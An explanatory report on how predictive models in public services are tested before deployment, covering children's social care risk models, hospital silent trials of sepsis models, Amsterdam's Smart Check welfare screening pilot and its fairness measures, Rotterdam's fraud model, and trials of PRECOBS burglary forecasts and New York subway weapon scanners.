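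Developers often report a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen other case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the base rate doesn't affect AUC, it is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how many flags will be wrong. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, advises departments to test on local data and to pay more attention to precision at the local rate of disease than to AUC.

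### Predicting risk in English children's services

What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research centre, set its threshold before testing whether machine learning could predict which children's cases would become more serious. Vicky Clayton, Michael Sanders and three colleagues published the study in September 2020. They had three to seven years of data from four local authorities, in the North West, South West, West Midlands and South East, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*.

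Practitioners in each authority chose two outcomes to predict. All eight models were designed to predict whether a case would escalate after a point at which a social worker had to decide whether or how far to intervene. One predicted whether a child whose case had just closed with no further action would come back within 12 months and then go onto a child protection plan or into care. Another predicted whether families who had finished a course of early help would need statutory services within a year.

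The researchers built four versions of each model to see whether text from social workers' reports and assessments improved the predictions, and what happened when a model could learn only from earlier cases, as it would have to in real use. They then tested each version on cases it had not seen but whose outcomes were known.

The researchers had decided beforehand that a model would be a success if its "average precision" was above 0.65, as Children & Young People Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) explains. To calculate this, the model ranks all the children by risk, and the researchers work out its precision at every cut-off, from flagging only the few highest scores to flagging enough children to find every true case. Average precision combines these results into a single number. Community Care describes the threshold as 65% precision, which is a different measure.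 A model that ranked children at random would score about the same as the base rate, which was 2–7% for seven of the outcomes and 17% at most. A score of 0.65 is therefore far better than chance, although the researchers said they would want a higher score before anyone used a model in practice.

None of the models passed. Children & Young People Now reports 24 models, although four designs for each of eight outcomes would make 32. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong.

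If 500 of 10,000 children were at risk, a model that performed like this would find 100 of them and wrongly flag another 150. Picking 250 children at random would find about 12 of those at risk, so the models had probably learned some real signs of risk. But they would have missed the other 400 at-risk children, and the researchers worried that a low score might discourage social workers from following up a valid concern.

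*Bad decisions*, on the campaign site Rights for Children, gives the second figure as three out of five "children not considered in need of help" wrongly flagged. In this example, that would be 5,700 children instead of 150. The mistake resembles the confusion over AURA's 95% in Los Angeles, and it shows why a stopping rule should state what each percentage is a percentage of.

Adding text improved the predictions in some scenarios and made them worse in others. This surprised Sanders, who had found a large benefit from text in earlier research in a single borough. He thought the likely explanation was that recording systems, ways of working and staff change, so notes from a few years ago are a poor guide to what the same words mean now. More cases might have improved just over half of the models, but data from further back probably would not have helped.

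Clayton, Sanders and colleagues found no evidence that the models worked well in children's social care, and said that councils already piloting such tools should be open about the problems. They did not claim that machine learning could never work there. Sanders said that anyone who believed it did work should publish their models' performance, and offered to make the study's code public so that others could look for mistakes. In the study's survey of 129 social workers, only 26% supported the most popular use, identifying families for early help, and 34% thought nobody should use predictive tools at all.

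This is a strong negative result for the data and methods tested, mainly because the researchers committed to a threshold they considered low. It has two limits as a guide to deployment. The threshold was a fixed number rather than a comparison with social workers, who might also miss most of the children whose cases later escalate. The threshold also defined success without committing the four councils to anything if the models failed, so it was not quite a stopping rule. The Department for Education responded that it expected more local authorities to use machine learning in the coming years.

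### Would newer methods do better?

The study predates today's large language models, which are much better at extracting meaning from long, messy case notes, so its finding about text may not apply to them. But even a model that reads old notes better would have to cope with changes in how social workers write and when they intervene, and the outcome it was predicting would still be rare. Rights for Children also describes a challenge in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict six life outcomes from almost 13,000 data points. None succeeded, and the most complicated methods did no better than much simpler ones. This suggests the limit lay partly in the data or in how predictable people's lives are, though the challenge also predates today's models.

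Some later results look better, but only a model's average precision would show whether it passes the 2020 threshold. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* (2025) linked several sets of routine records and reported an AUC of 0.75, which it calls promising, though it also found possible bias. Ten of the models in the 2020 study had AUCs above 0.65 and still failed. Clayton, Sanders and colleagues called a good AUC an "easy win", because a model can get one largely by recognising the many children who are not at risk.

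In *Beware the algorithm*, Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026) searched 5,393 records and found 37 empirical studies of predictive analytics in children's services. They argue that councils and agencies often adopt these tools without enough scrutiny of their accuracy or social consequences.

Councils have meanwhile taken up other kinds of AI. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) found that 79% of the 110 English authorities that responded to its survey were using AI in children's services. Nearly all of those used Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant, and 53% used Magic Notes, a social care tool. The popularity of these tools is not evidence that risk prediction now works. The survey also suggests that many councils would struggle to repeat the 2020 study on their own records. Only a third had data staff who regularly use statistical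 methods such as regression, and about half of that third said these staff were only partly trained in the methods or not trained at all. The Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) recommends a testing stage and a separate pre-deployment stage, but councils don't have to follow it.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals can test a model on current patients without affecting their care by running a silent trial. The finished model runs on live data in the hospital's own systems, but clinicians never see its predictions. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent trials in 16 countries.

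*The silent trial* describes a model that a clinical team turned down at this stage. Its AUC was 0.90 on past data but 0.50 on live data, which is no better than chance. If the team had gone straight to a clinical trial, the errors could have harmed patients. The team kept that version out of use, looked for changes in the data and sources of bias, and added more clinical information. The revised model reached an AUC of 0.85 on data from the first silent trial and 0.91 on data from a second.

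A drop that large is probably unusual. *DEPLOYR* (2023) reports silent trials of twelve models that predict laboratory test results, in which the AUC was generally several percentage points lower than on past data. It recommends that hospitals base the final decision to deploy on figures from the silent trial.

Dutta and colleagues ran one of the largest silent trials, covering 198,494 visits to nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in the northeastern United States between March and August 2024. They tested the second version of a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, after training it on the group's own patients. By the definition used in that training, 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. At the most balanced cut-off, the model would have flagged 82.4% of visits with sepsis and 19.3% of visits without it. About 37,000 of the roughly 42,000 flagged visits would have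 been false alarms, giving a precision of 11.4%. The typical warning came 3.4 hours before sepsis began.

People could reasonably disagree about whether these results justify using the model. Clinicians would have to check about nine patients to find one with sepsis, which may be worthwhile for a condition in which every hour of delay matters. Dutta and colleagues concluded that the false alarms might limit the model's usefulness unless hospitals chose cut-offs and uses carefully. They ran the trial before the group considered using the model, and did not report what the group decided.

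Even a silent trial can overstate a model's performance, because it leaves out how staff respond to alerts. Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for a while after it goes off. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated this for a version of the same Epic model without local training, and the AUC fell to 0.53 because muting after early false alarms also blocked later correct alerts.

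Many hospitals do no local testing. In a 2023 survey, 65% of non-federal US hospitals used predictive models built into their health record systems, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Richer hospitals were more likely to do both.

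### How tests on past records mislead

The recorded outcome may be a decision that staff made. Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Tool* (2019) describes a model that predicts whether a report of abuse or neglect will lead to the child's removal from home if the department investigates. If past caseworkers removed children from poor families too readily, the model will learn that pattern, and the test will count its agreement with their decisions as success. Children who came to harm without anyone noticing will count as safe. The outcomes in the What Works study have the same weakness, since a child protection plan is a decision by professionals. The past investigations from which Amsterdam's Smart Check learned have it too.

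A partial remedy is to check the model against outcomes that staff don't decide. The Centre for Social Data Analytics did this in Douglas County by comparing the model's scores with later critical incidents, including deaths and near-deaths. Such events are rare, so the check can't be very precise.

Information from the future can also leak into a test. A sepsis model may score well because its data include a doctor's order for antibiotics, when the doctor already suspects an infection. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of the first version of Epic's model, whose AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the evaluators counted only predictions made before treatment began. The second version held up much better without predictions made after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures. But its AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 on only the predictions made before the first lactic acid test, another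 common sign that a doctor is worried. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) advises hospitals to check, before deployment, that the information behind a model's good results will be available when they most need a prediction.

Leaks can be subtler than this. A team may exclude patients from its test using information that was not available at the time of the prediction. DEPLOYR describes this as a common fault that silent trials can reveal. Some data in a hospital's archive also appear to have been available immediately when they actually arrived later. Programming mistakes can have a similar effect, as one did with a violence prediction model at West Midlands Police.

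The last problem is changing the threshold after seeing the results. *Validation of a prediction model for early reconnection after cryoballoon ablation* tested a model for a heart procedure on new patients and found that its recall had fallen from 70% to 38%. Changing the threshold score from −6.7 to −7.2 restored reasonable performance. The change may well be sensible, but the researchers chose the new threshold using data from the patients on whom the old one had failed, so only a further set of patients can show whether it works.

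Changing the measure of success is more tempting and harder for outsiders to spot. If Clayton, Sanders and colleagues had switched from average precision to AUC after seeing their results, and kept the threshold at 0.65, they could have announced that ten models had passed. Instead, they reported the AUCs and explained why these didn't count, which was much easier because they had already committed to average precision.

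## A worked case: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Amsterdam's welfare department wrote down what it wanted from a screening model, checked how well its caseworkers did the same job, and then tried the model, called Smart Check, on live applications. The results were disappointing, and the city dropped it in November 2023. The decision is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the code, several versions of the model and summaries of its results.

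When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home, any of which may delay the first payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article is the Pulitzer Center's copy of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

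The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It had previously used a cruder tool, the Fraud Scorecard, whose risk factors included gender, neighbourhood and parenthood. Officials also had in mind a national scandal in which the Dutch government, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

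According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city's internal documents set out four aims: to investigate fewer applicants, to reject a higher share of those investigated, to avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and to do better than human caseworkers. In one document, the city predicted that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back.

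### The model and its training data

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns how much each value of each feature (a piece of information about the applicant) should raise or lower a risk score, then adds up the effects. Staff could therefore see which features gave an application a high score, which is much harder with most machine learning models.

The model used 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. Any application with a score above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee there would check whether the application warranted an investigation and another would carry it out. A third employee,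 in a different department, would decide on the benefit, so the model could not itself refuse anyone welfare.

The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. This difference is unsurprising because the city had mostly investigated people it already suspected, but it made the model likely to flag too many people in ordinary use. The model could also pick up any bias in the caseworkers' past suspicions.

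The labels were also less reliable than a record of proven fraud would be, because "worth investigating" is a judgement and the city admitted that its staff could interpret it differently.

### Four ways to measure fairness

The city wanted the model to work equally well for different groups, but "equally well" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

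| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The other three measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants, though by very different amounts. The false positive rate was 70% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants, but the false positive share was only 29% higher.

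The measures disagree because they are linked by simple arithmetic:

- False positive share = flag rate × false discovery rate
- False positive share = false positive rate × the share of the group not worth investigating

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants 1.53 times as often as Dutch applicants, and those flags were wrong 0.84 times as often. Multiplying the two gives 1.29, the ratio between the groups' false positive shares. The second equation shows that staff had labelled about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones as worth investigating. Both figures are many times higher than the caseworkers' usual 7%, so this data was very different from the applications the model would eventually screen.

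When two groups have different true rates, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot have the same flag rate, false discovery rate and false positive rate for both. If the first two rates are equal, the same share of each group is wrongly flagged, and dividing that share by different shares of blameless people gives different false positive rates. A very unfair model could still improve on all three measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another seems too strong.

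Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. Officials were mainly worried about how needless investigations affect people, and equalising this measure spreads those investigations evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions rather than the model's overall effect on vulnerable people.

This is a reasonable choice, but it doesn't guarantee that blameless applicants in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, as many people would expect from a fair model. If the city had succeeded completely, with a false positive share of 15% for both groups in this data, the model would still have wrongly flagged 28% of blameless Dutch applicants and 37% of blameless non-Dutch applicants. Someone has to decide whether that difference is acceptable. In Amsterdam, the project's officials did so years before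 most elected councillors had heard of the model.

### The clients' objection and the first test

While building Smart Check, the city completed a data protection impact assessment and a fundamental rights and algorithms impact assessment. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, which advised the city on behalf of its welfare clients, did not approve it. The council had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and advocates, and the team first presented the plan to it in late 2021.

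The council's questions led the team to use fewer features and to drop the applicant's age. But after two more meetings the council was still unconvinced, and in March 2022 it advised the city to end the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that running everybody's personal data through a model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That objection didn't depend on how well the model performed. Paul de Koning, a consultant who later managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed and said there was "too much emotion" in the group. The city went ahead with the experiment despite the council's advice.

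In May 2022 the team tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-investigated the flagged applications to see which flags were right, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

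The team ran the same bias check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, the team might have assumed that any bias in the model was being added to a neutral process.

The team knew the city would cancel the project if the bias remained. The team tried reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts during training. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the cases not worth investigating, it did the reverse. The retrained model learned from data in which non-Western applicants seemed less suspicious than in the original records.

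As intended, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. The model also looked fairer overall than the caseworkers, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than they were. De Koning said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

But the team had corrected only for nationality. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and reweighting widened that gap. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher who advised the city, warned officials that a model can be fair to migrants on average and to women on average but still be unfair to migrant women, and that there are far too many such combinations to check them all.

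### The pilot

Officials told the city council about Smart Check in March 2023, the month they had planned to start the pilot. In the public algorithm register, the city said the model could judge applications better than a staff member and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry is now marked "Out of use", but it still lists these advantages and gives none of the pilot's results.

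According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered all incoming applications. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives the start as April. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Caseworkers, at their usual rate of about 7%, would have flagged roughly 110 of them.

The model led to more investigations than the old process, although the city had built it to reduce them. Its flags were barely more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been. The bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

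The city's own account is more favourable. According to its platform, the final evaluation found that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. One of the pilot's goals was to reduce the proportion of false positives. If the model flagged many more people but was slightly more accurate, the proportion of mistakes would fall while the number of people wrongly investigated rose.

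Lighthouse Reports published a more detailed version, along with the aggregate results and code behind it, but its figures also have weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. The staff could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in the city's bias report.

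The bias finding may also be "inconclusive", to use the platform's word, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing groups. Suppose half the applicants were women. If the model had wrongly flagged 5% of the men and 6.1% of the women (40 and 49 people), chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. If it had wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in thirty. The 22% difference could therefore be strong evidence of bias or hardly any, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged.

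### Who stopped it, and why

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to stop using the model. He argued that it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful or necessary enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot.

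His reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. At a council meeting a few months later, he added that he would have found it very hard to defend a pilot in which the algorithm was heavily biased, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. De Koning agreed that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, but he and others on the team did not think this was a reason to scrap it. They wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it.

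Councillors then asked for a technical session on the evaluation, and in April 2024 they agreed with alderman Groot Wassink that the city should neither extend the pilot nor develop the model further. On its platform, the city describes the final decision as the council's, but Groot Wassink had announced the stop about five months earlier.

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It warned that this figure was rough because existing staff had done most of the work. If the predicted savings of €2.4 million a year had been realistic, the model would have paid for itself in under three months, so cost alone is unlikely to explain the decision not to deploy it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, still wondered what else the money could have bought, such as more staff for personal contact with residents.

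Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives politics a larger role, and describes officials killing the project "as political pressure mounted". Groot Wassink's explanation partly supports this, since he talked about the criticism he would have faced. But the model was so hard to defend because of the pilot's results. If it had clearly cut the number of investigations and shown no sign of bias, it would have been easier to continue, even though the Participation Council would probably still have opposed it.

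### Was it right to stop?

The team had a fairly good case for more time. Lighthouse Reports thinks the pilot's threshold of 0.56 was too low, and that the city could easily have fixed the excess flagging by raising it. This is very plausible given how unusual the training data were. A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations and probably more accurate flags.

With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more of the applications that contained errors. None of the four aims explicitly covered recall, so a model that flagged only a few blatant cases might have met the first two aims while finding very little. There is also little reason to think a higher threshold would have fixed the bias. It would have reduced wrong flags for both men and women, but the gap between them could have shrunk or grown, and the city would have needed another pilot to find out which.

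The larger problem was the pilot's design. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center says that a human reviewed the same applications at the same time. These accounts could both be true, because according to the city's register entry, an enforcement employee checked each application the model had flagged. The city could learn from those checks how many flags were wrong, but not which applications a caseworker would have flagged without the model.

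The city could have avoided this fairly easily by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers and the other half to the model, or by asking caseworkers to record their own choice before they saw the model's. Without such a comparison, it could judge the model only against figures from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

The lack of a comparison with caseworkers matters most for judging the model's bias. In the pilot, the model more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, as caseworkers had in 2022. The pilot didn't show whether the model was more biased than the caseworkers, less biased or equally biased. By stopping, the city returned applicants to a process known to be biased against the same groups. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, said the decision was "a bit like no decision".

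Whether the four aims worked as a stopping rule depends on which of them one looks at.

| Aim | Pilot result, according to Lighthouse Reports | What the pilot could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate fewer applicants | More investigations | A clear failure at this threshold |
| Reject a higher share of those investigated | Little change in how often flags were right | Only a comparison with earlier figures |
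| Avoid bias against vulnerable groups | Women and Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often | Uncertain, given the small sample |
| Do better than caseworkers | No clear improvement | No direct comparison |

Because the team had written down its aims, it couldn't easily present the pilot as a success by pointing to something else, such as the model's explainability. De Koning said the city had wanted to "see if it was going to work" instead of insisting that it must. The bias aim came closest to a stopping rule, since the team understood before the pilot that failing to meet it would end the project.

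But Lighthouse Reports gives no numerical threshold for any of the aims, and the city does not seem to have decided in advance what to do if the model met some and missed others. The team could therefore see the pilot as a reason for another year of work, and the alderman could see it as a reason to stop. The disagreement ended because the alderman had the authority to decide.

Groot Wassink also relied on the aim with the weakest evidence, and he applied it in a form no system could satisfy. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city failed to develop an algorithm that was "fair beyond doubt", which is a similar standard. No pilot can prove that a model never discriminates, and the caseworkers would have failed the same test. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff.

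A decent answer to Chen is that the city already had caseworkers, so it was fair to expect evidence that a new system was better. A model also applies the same error to every application, while caseworkers' errors vary from person to person. After four years of work, Smart Check hadn't shown a clear benefit, and on Lighthouse Reports' figures it had increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce. That seems a sufficient reason to stop, and a stronger one than Groot Wassink gave.

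The city's follow-up was the weaker part of its decision. It promised a report on bias in the human process, then postponed it several times. *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter to the council, describes Groot Wassink's plan for a new pilot without a model. Enforcement staff would still check people because of specific signals, but would also check some at random to see whether bias affects whom they choose.

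Random checks would show how common problems are among people nobody suspected, and therefore how many problems caseworkers miss, which Smart Check's training data could not show. A city that ran these checks first would know much more about whether it needed a model, and would have better data for training one. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, has ruled out any further attempt to use AI to evaluate applicants.

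### Rotterdam's four years without a bias test

Rotterdam built a welfare fraud model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021. The model ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year, according to *Suspicion Machines Methodology* by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues. The model used 315 features, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

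The model's code included a script to test whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were overrepresented among those with the highest scores. The city confirmed to Braun and colleagues that it had not used the script. They ran similar tests and found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch. They had no data on how often the flags were right for each group, so they could compare only flag rates, not the other three measures that Lighthouse Reports later calculated for Amsterdam.

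The model wasn't very good at finding fraud either. In its own evaluation, Rotterdam found it only 50% better than choosing people at random. If 20 in every 100 randomly chosen recipients had committed fraud, about 30 in every 100 selected by the model would have done so, and the other 70 would have been investigated needlessly. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell reviewed the model's performance curve for Braun and colleagues and called it "essentially random guessing".

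Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021, after later internal assessments found bias it could not remove, the city said. That September, its audit office explained a report on the ethics of the city's algorithms to a council committee, and the executive accepted all the recommendations, according to Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*. The Pulitzer Center credits the suspension to Lighthouse Reports' 2023 investigation, but by then the model had been out of use for more than a year.

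## Live trials that ended without a rollout

A test on past records can show how often a model would have been right, but not what happens once people act on its predictions. In a pilot, staff may follow the system's advice, ignore it, or find that checking it takes longer than doing the work themselves. The people it affects may change their behaviour too. The organisation also learns how much staff time the system needs, and whether its own data and computers can support it.

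Acting on a prediction makes it harder to check, though. If police patrol a street where software has forecast a burglary and nobody breaks in, the patrol may have scared off a burglar or the forecast may have been wrong. To tell the two apart, the police need some similar forecasts that they don't act on.

### How to design a pilot

The comparison group should go through the old process while the pilot group goes through the new one. Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check had no such group. Choosing the groups at random makes them alike on average, apart from whether the system is used.

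An organisation can randomise individual cases, places or periods of time. Randomising individual cases usually gives the largest sample, but staff who see the system's advice on half their cases may start to handle the other half differently. Randomising whole districts reduces this problem but requires many districts. *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* (Gerstner and Dohse, 2023) cites two predictive policing trials, in Shreveport in the United States and in North Rhine-Westphalia in Germany, that produced no useful results because they had too few areas or too few crimes.

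How long a pilot should run depends on how many cases it will cover. As a rule of thumb, a pilot has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference if each group has about 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² cases, where p is the share of cases with the outcome, averaged across the groups, and d is the difference in that share between them. If a tool cuts the share of wrong benefit decisions from 10% to 5%, each group needs about 440 cases. If it cuts the share only to 8%, each group needs nearly 3,300.

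Staff also need time to get used to a tool. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin et al., 2026), a review by three French government inspectorates, found that gains appeared only after a period of learning and fine-tuning. A pilot of a few weeks could therefore end before a good tool shows any benefit. It could also make a poor tool look better than it is, if staff work harder because they are being watched.

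A trial should measure an outcome as close as possible to the system's purpose. A benefits office testing an assistant needs to know whether its decisions are quicker and more often correct, and at what cost. Asking staff whether they like the assistant is easier but doesn't answer this. Cunéo and colleagues criticise the French state's usual method of valuing digital projects because it ignores indirect costs, the system's life cycle and whether it could work on a larger scale. All of these are easy to miss in a pilot, where a small team can look after a few dozen users by hand.

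The evaluator should have no stake in the result. Gerstner and Dohse agree with critics that developers have mostly evaluated predictive policing projects themselves, if anyone has. German state police offices have reported positive effects from their own evaluations, which the University of Freiburg considers "a bit questionable". The plan should also set a date for deciding whether to deploy the system, or the pilot may become permanent or end without a decision.

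### Two trials of burglary forecasts

Burglars often strike again near a recent break-in, and PRECOBS tries to predict where these "near repeats" will happen. When a police operator accepts one of its alarms, local officers patrol within 500 metres of the first burglary, usually for seven days. Burglaries in Baden-Württemberg rose steeply between 2007 and 2014, so the state's criminal police office tried PRECOBS in and around Stuttgart and Karlsruhe. The office commissioned a Max Planck institute that studies crime to evaluate the results.

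The first evaluation of PRECOBS covered six months from the end of October 2015 and had no randomised comparison group. Alarms that drew more police activity tended to have fewer follow-up burglaries, but this result was not statistically robust. Gerstner (2019) concluded in *Predictive Policing* that forecasting was possible to a certain extent and that the preventive effects were moderate. The police kept using PRECOBS until December 2016, then let the licence lapse, partly because the evaluation had been inconclusive.

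They started again in August 2017 to gather more experience, so the period from 2015 to 2019 included a seven-month break. Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner (LfDI) said in *Big Data bei der Polizei?* (October 2017) that the first evaluation had found hardly any positive effects. This is harsher than the researchers' own view that the benefit remained uncertain.

For the second pilot, the researchers added what they describe as the first true experiment in an evaluation of German police work. After accepting an alarm, the operator typed its number into a web application, which randomly forwarded it to the local police or kept it silent, with even odds. After a silent alarm, local officers responded to the burglary as they normally would. Operators could still send extra patrols if burglaries clustered unusually in one place, and five such cases arose.

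Gerstner and Dohse defended withholding PRECOBS warnings from the police, arguing that nobody had shown that the system prevented burglaries and that responding to its alarms took officers away from work that might be more useful. The same argument applies to most pilots, because organisations run them when they don't yet know whether a system helps.

The results differed by type of alarm. PRECOBS raised automatic alarms for burglaries inside areas it had marked as prone to near repeats. Operators could also make a forecast for a burglary just outside such an area.

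| Share of alarms with no follow-up burglary | Forwarded to local police | Kept silent |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic alarms | 82% | 67% |
| Operator forecasts | 73% | 84% |

Forwarding seemed to help with automatic alarms and make things worse with operator forecasts, but neither difference was statistically significant. The pilot was probably too small to tell. By the rule of thumb above, detecting a gap of 15 percentage points would take about 135 automatic alarms in each group. The police forwarded only 273 alarms of all kinds in eleven months, and automatic ones were rare during the experiment.

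Gerstner and Dohse then adjusted for police presence and for the distances to the nearest main road and the marked area. After adjustment, a forwarded alarm led to 0.29 fewer follow-up burglaries on average, a statistically significant effect. Silent alarms were followed by about 0.42 burglaries on average, so the reduction is large in relative terms, but the police would still have to respond to three or four alarms to prevent one burglary.

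This estimate warrants caution because the operator forecasts showed an effect only after the analysis adjusted for police presence. Forwarding an alarm is supposed to increase police presence, and adjusting for something that the treatment changes can undo the benefit of choosing groups at random. The analysis also couldn't detect burglars who moved to the next town.

Even if the estimate is right, preventing a burglary took a lot of police time. The police spent an average of 79 hours on each alarm in Stuttgart and 31 in Karlsruhe. If the average effect held in both places, preventing one burglary took about 270 hours of police work in Stuttgart and 107 in Karlsruhe. Some of that work would have happened anyway, since police presence also rose after burglaries without a forwarded alarm, though by less.

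Without an experiment, PRECOBS could easily have looked successful, because burglaries were falling all over Germany. Between the winters of the two pilots, they fell by about 20% in the Stuttgart police area and 45% in the Karlsruhe one, while the national total fell from 167,136 in 2015 to 116,540 in 2017. The two operators and two senior detectives whom the researchers interviewed also liked the software, mainly because it gave them a quick overview of recent crime. The police could get such an overview without paying for forecasts, and both detectives mentioned the cost.

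The state gave up PRECOBS in 2019, but the evaluation of the second pilot didn't come out until July 2023, so nobody could compare the decision with the full evidence before then. In hindsight the decision looks reasonable. PRECOBS may well have prevented some burglaries, but it took a great deal of patrol time, and burglaries were declining.

### Weapon scanners in the New York subway

In March 2024 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced that the city would test weapon scanners in the subway. The scanners, made by Evolv, look like walk-through metal detectors and use sensors and AI to tell weapons from other objects. Adams already thought highly of them, and CBS News quotes him calling the technology "a game-changer for the transportation system across the globe". The city had good reason to do its own test, because Evolv faced accusations that it had doctored software test results to make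 its scanners look more effective (Fortune, 2024).

The police ran the pilot at 20 stations for 30 days from late July. In 2,749 scans they found 12 knives and no guns, and recorded 118 false positives. They reported a false positive rate of 4.29%, which is 118 divided by the total number of scans.

That percentage makes the scanners sound more accurate than they were. If each of the 12 knives also triggered an alert, there were 130 alerts, and about 9% of them were correct. None of them correctly identified a gun. At the trial's rate, scanning a million riders would produce about 43,000 false alerts, and an officer would have to resolve each one while other people waited.

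Finding no guns doesn't prove that the scanners can't detect them, because perhaps nobody scanned was carrying one. Zero guns in 2,749 scans is compatible with up to about one rider in 900 carrying a gun. Riders could also refuse the search, so a person with a gun could presumably have avoided it. The police could have measured what share of guns the scanners detected by sending plain-clothes officers through with unloaded guns. They would have needed a much bigger trial, and similar stations without scanners for comparison, to find out whether the scanners deterred crime. ArcaMax reported an average of about 91 scans a day across all the stations.

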